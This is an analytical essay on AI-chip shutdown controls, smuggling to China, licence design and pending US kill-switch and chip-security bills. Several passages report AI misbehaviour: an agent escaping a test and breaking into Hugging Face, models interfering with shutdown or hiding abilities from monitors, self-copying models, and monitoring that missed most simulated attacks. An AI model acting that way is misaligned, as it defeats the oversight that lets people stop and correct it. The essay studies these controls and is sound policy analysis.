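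Some buyers also have links to the Chinese state. Kondi (2026) found in *Covert Compute* that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips is very few, but the count includes only chips that public records mention explicitly. Tom's Hardware reported another case in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This doesn't prove that the Chinese government would pay for an attack on a chip lock, but a designer would be unwise to rule it out.

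A company that only wants cheap computing will give up once bypassing the lock costs more than the alternatives, but a government might keep paying well past that point because it values computing power for more than profit.

The law also treats car thieves and chip smugglers differently. Britain has banned devices for stealing cars. In China, selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so a company there could perhaps sell an unlocking service openly. The United States can prosecute smugglers elsewhere, but its enforcement budget is small for the job. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

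### One defeat, thousands of chips

Bypassing a lock requires developing a method and then applying it to each chip. If the method costs F to develop and c per chip to apply, a buyer with n chips pays F/n + c per chip.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a method costs $50 million and applying it costs almost nothing. A buyer with 1,000 chips would pay $50,000 per chip, as much as the chip itself. With 10,000 chips, the cost falls to $5,000 per chip, and with 100,000 it falls to $500, or 1% of the chip's price. Making the method harder to develop therefore stops small buyers but hardly affects a large buyer or a company that sells the method to others. To deter them, the designer has to raise the cost of applying the method to each chip.

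If all chips shared a secret key, anyone who extracted it from one chip could imitate the rest. If each chip has its own key, the attacker has to extract every key separately. Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 at the factory, according to Ansari. But separate keys don't help if the attacker finds a mistake in the firmware or circuitry that all the chips share, or steals the key that the authority uses to sign licences.

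Physical protection can also make it more expensive to repeat the bypass on each chip. Suppose that getting past a sealed enclosure costs $20,000 per chip and ruins one chip in five. A buyer who pays $50,000 per chip then spends $87,500 for each one that works, and that figure doesn't fall as they buy more chips. The extra $37,500 is a serious penalty, but some customers might pay it. Epoch AI lists one batch of smuggled chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million in China, and another that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million.

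The embedded off-switch spreads thousands of checks across the chip, so breaking one achieves little, but Ansari notes that all of them are exposed. FlexHEG's single sealed processor is easier to protect, but one successful attack on it is enough to defeat it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into the protected areas of commercial processors, which Ansari takes as a warning that such security is hard to get right.

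Ansari therefore argues for locks that reveal tampering, rather than unbreakable locks, and compares this to the inspection of nuclear sites. This standard makes sense for a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it achieves little for a smuggled chip, because no inspector will see the evidence of tampering.

### The limit that Nvidia removed by accident

The closest precedent on graphics chips is a limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on its RTX 3060 card in early 2021. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted this one to reach gamers, according to Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down*. The card slowed down when it detected mining of Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency.

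Nvidia was confident the limit would hold. It said the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) would verify one another in a "secure handshake", and that going back to an older driver wouldn't remove the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

Nvidia's mining limit on the RTX 3060 failed within about a month. Nvidia gave developers a test driver that did not fully enforce the limit, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two technology sites confirmed the card could mine at full speed with it. Nvidia said it had inadvertently included code that removed the limit, and it withdrew the driver. By then people had copies, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the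 limit "now almost irrelevant", although the driver worked only in some configurations.

This episode shows that a company able to update a lock can also undo it by mistake, and can't then reverse the mistake. Rollback protection wouldn't have helped, because the driver that undid the limit was new. The episode doesn't show that outsiders can break a strong lock. Unofficial workarounds had been reported a week earlier, but this driver came from Nvidia itself, so it passed the handshake.

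A shutdown control delivered as a firmware update would have the same weakness, unlike checks built into the circuitry. Nvidia would presumably take more care with a national-security control than with one meant to help gamers, but a single careless release while the chips are still valuable could disable the control on every chip whose owner kept a copy.

### Keeping the licences coming

A smuggler might not have to break the lock. Transformer describes the usual route, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Sellers have told reporters they label shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS.

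A licence that needs regular renewal would make this harder, because the shell company couldn't disappear after the sale; somebody would have to keep applying for as long as the chips ran. But an authority that didn't know where the chips were might keep granting the licences. Criminals exploit the same kind of weakness when they trick phone owners into giving up their passwords, which lets them open the lock without breaking it.

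Basic questions would expose some of these buyers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. CNAS recommends requiring foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips aren't in China. Combined with licences, this requirement would make a diverted chip stop working soon after its owner failed to prove where it was.

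### How many chips are smuggled?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as two or more.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted, according to indictments and news reports. It reduces that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000, but the result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

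The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 or as many as 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, giving a total of about 700,000 chips. The two results are fairly close, which is reassuring because they rest mostly on different evidence. The largest case in the first estimate comes from an American indictment, while the second relies on press reports about dealers in China. A few smaller cases appear in both.

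A single case can change smuggling estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that 240,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, then raised the figure to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its overall smuggling estimate is 452,000 H100-equivalents.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could lower the number. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in late 2025 Nvidia's auditors couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Those chips account for about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, the list greatly overstates the diversion, though Epoch AI's model already includes the possibility that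 none of those chips went to China. But Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

Customs records are a separate way to check for smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. This is a large gap for one route, though trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

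Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that its chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", the first time he had said so publicly, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). His testimony settles whether smuggling happens but not how much. Nvidia has called it "a drop in the bucket". Epoch AI's median estimate is 3% of the world's stock, which fits that description, but it is also roughly a third of the computing power inside China.

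### How quickly would locked chips take over?

A mandate for new chips would leave existing ones unlocked, as the immobiliser laws mostly did with cars. But the stock of AI chips grows much faster than the number of cars, so the unlocked share would shrink faster. If the stock grows g-fold each year and nobody retires any chips, the unlocked share after t years is 1/g^t. With annual doubling, that is 12.5% after three years. A car fleet of constant size that replaces 7% of its cars each year would still be about 80% unprotected by then.

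AI computing power is growing faster than that. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the amount added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is growth in sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The number of chips grows much more slowly because each new generation is more powerful. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of 31%.

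| Unlocked share after | Stock doubles yearly | Computing power grows 2.5-fold | Number of chips grows 31% | Cars, 7% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 40% | 76% | 93% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 6% | 44% | 80% |
| 5 years | 3% | 1% | 26% | 70% |

Even as the share of chips without locks falls, their number stays the same until they wear out or cost too much to run. ChinaTalk estimated the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, and Nvidia alone is on course to ship another 23 million during the year. If every new chip had a lock from January 2027, more than 40 million H100-equivalents would still be unlocked, about 14 times what ChinaTalk estimates China can use in total.

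Waiting makes this worse. At 2.5-fold growth, a lock that arrived two years later, in January 2029, would leave about 250 million H100-equivalents unlocked. Most would belong to companies with no wish to help smugglers, but data centres sell their old chips when they replace equipment. A lock on new chips would also raise the price of unlocked ones, giving more owners a reason to sell.

### Older, Chinese-made and rented chips

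Displacement could undermine a chip lock more than it undermined immobilisers, because a developer needs enough computing power rather than a particular chip. ChinaTalk's estimate shows how many sources of computing power Chinese developers already have.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | What a lock on new American chips could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | Future sales |
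| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | Chips smuggled from now on |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | Nothing |
| Rented abroad | about 1,026,000 | 36% | Only if licences restricted who could rent |

On these figures, even if a lock had stopped all smuggling from the start, China would still have had 84% of the computing power it had. With Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling, it would have had about 78%. Both percentages rest on the unlikely assumption that buyers wouldn't have replaced any of the missing chips.

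Older chips are the easiest substitute for a smuggler, who can sell them through the same routes to the same buyers. These chips need more electricity and space than new ones to do the same work, so they become a worse substitute each year. Unprotected Hondas and Toyotas stayed attractive to American thieves for decades, but a ten-year-old car still drives as well as most people need, while a ten-year-old AI chip would be far behind the newest ones.

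Chinese-made chips are improving but remain far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

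On paper, though, one year of Huawei's output exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real contribution smaller. Some of its chips also depend on smuggled or stockpiled foreign memory, which a lock on finished American chips wouldn't affect. Epoch AI thinks more smuggled memory would help Huawei but not make it competitive. It estimates that even with ten times China's expected domestic memory supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

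Chinese developers can also rent the newest American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used restricted chips belonging to a firm in Jakarta, an arrangement that lawyers considered legal. Grunewald explains that renting was generally allowed as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was still working out how much Chinese companies were doing this. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called the practice unacceptable at the December hearing.

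A shutdown control aimed at stolen chips would not stop developers from renting chips, because a rented chip is where its licence says it should be. The new American rule on renting matters more, provided that cloud companies know who their customers really are. A developer that one company turns away can split its work among several others, as Ansari points out. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems too optimistic about the controls, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

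### Would a 40% reduction be enough?

Immobilisers cut a car's risk of theft by about 40%, which made them well worth their cost. Each prevented theft spared someone a loss, however many other cars thieves took. A similar cut to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would keep about 264,000 out of China and let 396,000 through.

Even a partial reduction in smuggling could still be worthwhile, because competition between countries is a matter of degree. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If smuggling doubled China's gain, that ratio would fall to about 15 to one. Preventing 40% of the smuggling would raise it to about 19 to one. American policymakers who want to slow China's progress would value that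 difference, and the smugglers' remaining customers would face higher prices and longer waits.

The case against the lock is strongest when the aim is to prevent something that needs to happen only once. If a training run on 100,000 H100s could produce a dangerous system, the remaining 396,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for almost four such runs at once. The danger is smaller than that, because the chips are spread among many owners and gathering 100,000 in one place might attract attention. But a government gathering them on its own territory wouldn't need to do it secretly. To keep every unlicensed group below the 100,000-chip threshold, the lock would have to stop nearly all large-scale diversion, and rented and Chinese-made chips would need controls too.

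The 40% figure may also be too high. The Dutch study found that theft of executive cars, which professionals target, fell by only 15%. At that rate, the lock would keep out about 99,000 H100-equivalents, and buyers could replace some of those by renting.

An average is a poor guide to how well a chip lock would work. Car thieves have very different skills, so a moderately good lock stops some of them year after year, but once one capable team finds a way around a chip lock, all buyers can use it. A chip lock might therefore prevent almost all diversion for three years and almost none afterwards. Those three years could justify the cost for a government trying to stay ahead, but a treaty that depended on the lock would need another way to detect forbidden training before they were up.

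## Could it stop a dangerous AI system in time?

A shutdown control that works by withholding licences would usually be too slow to stop a dangerous AI system. The company running the system can stop it much faster if it notices the danger and is willing to act. A control in the chip would matter mainly if the company refused to act, if thieves had the chips, or if countries wanted proof that their rivals had stopped too.

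The evidence on theft is little help here, because a lock can deter thieves even if it acts late and often fails. A smuggler who discovers weeks after the theft that an iPhone won't activate still loses money, and immobilisers paid for themselves even though they prevented fewer than half of thefts. An emergency stop, however, may have to work within minutes or hours, and on nearly every chip. If a dangerous system is running on 10,000 chips and each copy needs 16, a stop that works on 99% of the chips leaves 100 running, enough for six copies.

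Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown. Few people would dispute an owner's right to lock a stolen phone. In an AI emergency, managers or officials might have to act before they know whether the danger is real, cutting off a service that millions of people use.

### The trade-off in licence length

Suppose an authority issues chip licences that last for a time T and expire at evenly spread times. When it stops renewing them, some chips have a nearly new licence and others have one that is about to expire. The average chip keeps running for T/2, and the last one stops after T.

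Short licences therefore allow a quicker shutdown, but they also make accidents worse. If the authority's systems fail for a time d, shorter than the licence length T, the chips whose licences expire during the failure will stop. That is a share d/T of all lawful chips, assuming owners renew at the last moment. A one-day failure would stop about 3% of chips with 30-day licences, but every chip with a one-day licence.

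The table applies this to 100,000 chips. A chip-day is the work one chip does in a day.

| Licence length | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Work still possible after the cut-off | Lawful chips that a one-day outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1,500,000 chip-days | 3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 350,000 chip-days | 14% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50,000 chip-days | 100% |
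| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | about 2,100 chip-days | 100% |

Owners could protect themselves from outages by renewing early. If every chip always had at least two days left on its licence, a two-day outage would stop none of them, but a deliberate cut-off would also take at least two days to stop any of them. The authority can ease this problem only by making outages rare and short, for example by running several licence offices in different places.

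A licence that counts arithmetic operations instead of time sets no limit on how long a chip could take to stop, because an idle chip uses none of its allowance. An owner could leave the chip idle during an emergency and use the remaining operations later.

Even a day's warning may not be enough. In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI had relied on seven-day licences to stop the agent, only about one chip in seven would have stopped within a day of the alert.

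### What a direct stop command would add

A direct stop command would remove the wait for a chip's licence to expire. The authority would sign a message ordering the chip to stop, and the chip would stop on receiving it. This would be most useful if copies of a dangerous system were running in many companies' data centres, because the authority wouldn't have to wait for each company to act.

An owner could still block the command, and so might an AI system that had taken over the data centre's network. But a chip with a 30-day licence would stop within 30 days even if it never received the command, unless someone had defeated its lock.

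But the command would also make mistakes and theft more dangerous. A thief who stole the key that signs stop commands could turn off every chip the command can reach, whereas the key that signs licences would let the thief keep forbidden chips running but not stop anyone else's. At the Texas dealership, one password was apparently enough to disable more than 100 cars, and a single AI data centre may serve far more people than those cars did.

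A daily limit on shutdowns would suit a car dealership but not an emergency stop, which might need to reach many chips at once. As a compromise, a few officials could be allowed to order a stop that would lapse after a day unless a larger group confirmed it, though a false order could still do damage during that day.

### Stopping a model through its operator

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a much faster kind of stop. A central system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, including output for training and evaluation. Once someone decides to intervene, the system halts the job's output within 35 seconds. The system is fail-closed, meaning that model output also stops if the system goes down. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily than a licensing authority could, because a failure interrupts only its own research.

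To guarantee the same shutdown speed with licences, an authority would have to renew each chip's licence every 35 seconds. For 100,000 chips, it would have to issue about 2,900 licences a second, and a 35-second interruption in renewals would stop every chip.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a stop could come half an hour after the alert. Cutting the 35 seconds to one would hardly help. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would save more time but leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

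Detection may be the weakest step, and no switch, in software or in a chip, will help against an attack that nobody notices. Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. The results are from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and Anthropic may have improved its monitoring since.

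In addition to stopping models, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls for containing them in isolated environments during research and monitoring them closely once the company starts using them internally.

The American government has already stopped AI models through their operator. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Seven hours later, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had suspended access. Even if the chips had needed one-day licences to run, fewer than a third would have stopped by then.

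This was more precise than shutting down whole chips would have been, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. But it still went further than the order required. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

It is less clear that the order was justified. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the threat. The company believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government lifted the controls later that month.

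An operator's switch doesn't help if the operator refuses to use it. A company might deny that its system is dangerous, or the operator might be a government. The authorities could still enter a data centre in their own country and cut the power, probably sooner than most licences would expire. A chip-level control therefore adds most where the authorities can't go or don't know to look. Stolen chips are one example, because whoever has them is unlikely to run a monitoring system or respond when contacted.

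A model that copied itself onto other people's computers would be even harder to stop. The original operator could shut down its own copy but not the others. Withholding licences would help only if the authority knew which chips the copies were using, or was prepared to stop many innocent owners' chips as well.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require companies to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill doesn't require a kill switch in any chip. DW explains that a company would comply by disabling or slowing technical processes instead of using a physical switch.

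The bill covers models trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the earnings requirement would exempt a company's newest model, which has had no time to earn that much. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and could close this gap.

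The department could order a company to slow or shut down a model once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage also counts. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says it would let the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe, though the text is somewhat narrower than that.

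The bill's timetable doesn't suit a fast emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the bill sets no deadline in hours for obeying an order. The bill does make it difficult to delay an order by appealing. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

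A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order, and up to $2 million for other violations. Even the larger fine might not deter a company whose model earned $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, because ignoring a shutdown order could cost it less than obeying. The government could also seek a court order, which might matter more than the fine.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Anthropic's models, but it isn't clear that the bill would have covered either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The department could reply that once the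 agent had escaped, the test was no longer in a "controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill is about models that companies offer to others, so an unreleased model would still have been a poor fit. In Anthropic's case, a way around a model's safeguards isn't obviously a covered incident until the model does something with it.

The bill's other supporters include the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, all of which campaign for AI safeguards. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can shut down their agents will win customers and release products faster, just as good brakes let people drive faster. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though voters may feel differently about the bill's thresholds and powers.

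Published criticism has been more general. Some lawmakers argue that aggressive regulation could make American companies less competitive, according to *Congress Introduces AI Kill Switch Bill After OpenAI Cybersecurity Incident*. This bill would cost little for a company that can already stop its models, so the power it gives the government is probably a better reason for concern. The department would decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal against its own decision.

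In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. But he will then be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda, because his colleagues elected him chair of the Democratic caucus on 18 November.

### What an international halt would ask of chips

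An American law can't stop a dangerous project in another country, so some researchers want governments to prepare a joint halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare five plans for restricting or halting AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI a possible cause of human extinction.

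The plans differ greatly in what chips must be able to do. In one, which Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has done serious harm, then shut chips off completely or allow only work they can verify. Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. It needs no lock on the chips, because rival countries can easily check whether a chip factory is running, but existing chips could keep working. Under a plan based on deterrence, countries would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects and would use export controls to keep chips from rogue groups.

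How quickly a chip lock would have to act depends on what the treaty forbids. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 10^25 arithmetic operations as a ceiling that regulators might set for a training run. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take roughly 290,000 chip-days. If licences were on average half used at the cut-off, 100,000 chips with 30-day licences could still complete about five such runs, and the same number with seven-day licences could complete one. One-day licences would leave enough time for only about a sixth of a run, although a developer that had nearly finished could still complete it.

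With a ceiling 100 times higher, even 30-day licences would leave only enough computing power for 5% of a run. A treaty that bans only enormous training runs could therefore use long licences and avoid most accidental shutdowns. But the same proposal predicts that better algorithms will reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs, and it includes an expert panel to lower the ceiling as this happens. Licences would then have to become shorter.

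A treaty meant to stop existing models would need tighter control than one that only stops training, because using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Even a small group of unlicensed chips could matter. If copies of a dangerous model had spread widely, Barnett and colleagues think governments might also have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. They accept that such measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems exist would require more intrusive ones.

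Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what data centres do as technically ready. They give controls built into chips their lowest rating, meaning no working prototype exists. Their examples of ready data-centre measures include a chip kill switch, which is hard to reconcile with Ansari's finding that off-switches have no working prototype. The "ready" rating makes more sense for simpler measures, such as limiting the connections between chips.

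A halt in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, who can confirm that a data centre has shut down only if they have found it. Chip locks could eventually work at hidden sites too, but only if the chips there had them and the owners hadn't defeated them.

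## Will chip makers, buyers and governments accept it?

Chip makers, buyers and governments probably won't accept a shutdown control, at least in the next few years. Nvidia opposes one, China suspects that Nvidia's chips already contain one, and the sponsors of the main American bill on chip security added a clause to reassure people that the bill doesn't require one. Location verification, which shows where a chip is but leaves it running, has much better prospects. In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of it for exported AI chips, and Nvidia had just said it would impose its own version on some customers.

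### The case for controls in the hardware

Supporters of hardware controls, including researchers at CNAS and RAND, first point to the weakness of export rules. Those rules apply when a chip is sold, and the office that enforces them has little money to track it afterward. A control inside the chip goes wherever the chip goes and doesn't depend on customs officers in other countries finding the chip in a shipment.

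Hardware controls could also allow more trade. An official who can't find out what happens to chips after a sale has good reason to refuse a buyer they don't fully trust. Approving the sale would be less risky if the official could check on the chips later or let their licences lapse. The Chip Security Act draws on this idea. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Commerce Department recommend where export rules could be more flexible for chips that carry security mechanisms.

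That is the best reason for a chip maker to cooperate, since it could gain customers it can't serve now. But the department would only have to make recommendations, and a company that accepted the controls might never get the extra sales. The argument also doesn't require a kill switch, because if officials would approve a sale when they could see where the chips were, being able to disable them would add little.

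### Nvidia's objection and the buyers' fear

In a 2025 statement, Nvidia opposed backdoors and kill switches on security grounds. If a chip has a mechanism for stopping it, an unauthorised person could steal access to that mechanism, and the chip may be running a hospital's or a bank's systems. The disabled cars in Texas show that this risk is realistic. The objection is strongest against a direct stop command and weaker against expiring licences, since a stolen licence key can't stop a chip. It hardly applies to location verification, which can't stop a chip either, although a badly designed tracking system could still leak information about a customer's data centre.

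The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that foreign buyers won't trust a chip if the United States controls the switch. Chip makers can lose sales just because buyers can't rule out abuse, as with the fears over Chinese buses and American fighter jets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $50,000 for an AI chip it will use for four years, and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the chip will be shut off over a political dispute. If a shutdown costs the company half the chip's price on average, the expected loss over the four years is about $1,000, or 2% of the price. Most companies would accept that risk to get the best chip.

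A government might not accept a switch, because a dispute would stop all its chips on the same day. Buying some chips from another supplier would help, but spare Nvidia chips would stop with the rest. If the switch were compulsory, cautious countries would therefore probably keep part of their computing on other chips, even worse ones, rather than abandon American chips altogether. For now they have few alternatives, because Huawei is so far behind Nvidia. The foundation's argument will get stronger if that gap closes, and a switch would give foreign governments another reason to pay to close it.

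The sponsors of the Chip Security Act evidently took this worry seriously. The June text would require the Commerce Department to compare American AI chips with foreign ones every year. The department could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export-control powers couldn't deal with the foreign competition. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

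### China's suspicions and Nvidia's sales

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to meet American limits on exports to China. American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier, so China had some reason to ask about tracking. It also had a commercial reason to raise concerns, because buyers who gave up on Nvidia might turn to Huawei. No one has publicly shown that the H20 contained a hidden control.

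The summons may well have reduced Nvidia's sales, but we can't tell by how much, because American policy was changing at the same time. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The summons came just as sales could resume, so there was no normal period before it to compare with. Chinese companies that held back afterward might have feared a backdoor or their own regulator, but they might equally have feared that Washington would cut them off again.

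Later figures also don't show how many sales Nvidia lost in China because of suspicion of its chips. By December 2026 it had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Yet it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, so suspicion clearly hadn't driven away every Chinese buyer.

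China is also a poor guide to how other countries would react. The United States doesn't want China to have the most powerful chips, so Chinese distrust of those chips costs Nvidia few lawful sales. Distrust would hurt sales more in countries that can buy the chips freely. A better test would be a country where buyers became suspicious while American rules stayed the same, but no such case is known.

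China has also objected to the American legislation, calling three chip bills a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved in July 2026 to add them to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint covered tracking, a ban on selling advanced chips and limits on chip-making machines, so it isn't evidence that tracking alone would provoke China.

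### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act applies to chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. Under the June text, when such a chip leaves the United States or moves within or between foreign countries, it must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. An inspector could visit the buyer's data centre, a trusted company could regularly certify that it still had all its chips, or a server could locate the chips with timed signals. The Commerce Department could demand different mechanisms for different regions and companies, according to the risk.

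The Act exempts chips inside the United States and companies that only manufacture chips for others. It therefore puts the duty mainly on a few designers, such as Nvidia, and most of the inconvenience on customers abroad.

The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area. Like the wording that the bill's supporters quote, this is weaker than a ban. The difference matters because the department would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could then require the ones it thought appropriate. A future official who wanted a shutdown control might argue that the Act allows one even though it doesn't order one. Nvidia would reply that Congress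 had singled out kill switches as something it didn't want. Nvidia probably has the better argument, but a sentence forbidding kill switches would have avoided the dispute.

None of this would happen quickly. If the June deadlines became law at the end of 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year. It would have to give Congress the first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028, and a requirement based on that study could come as late as the end of 2030.

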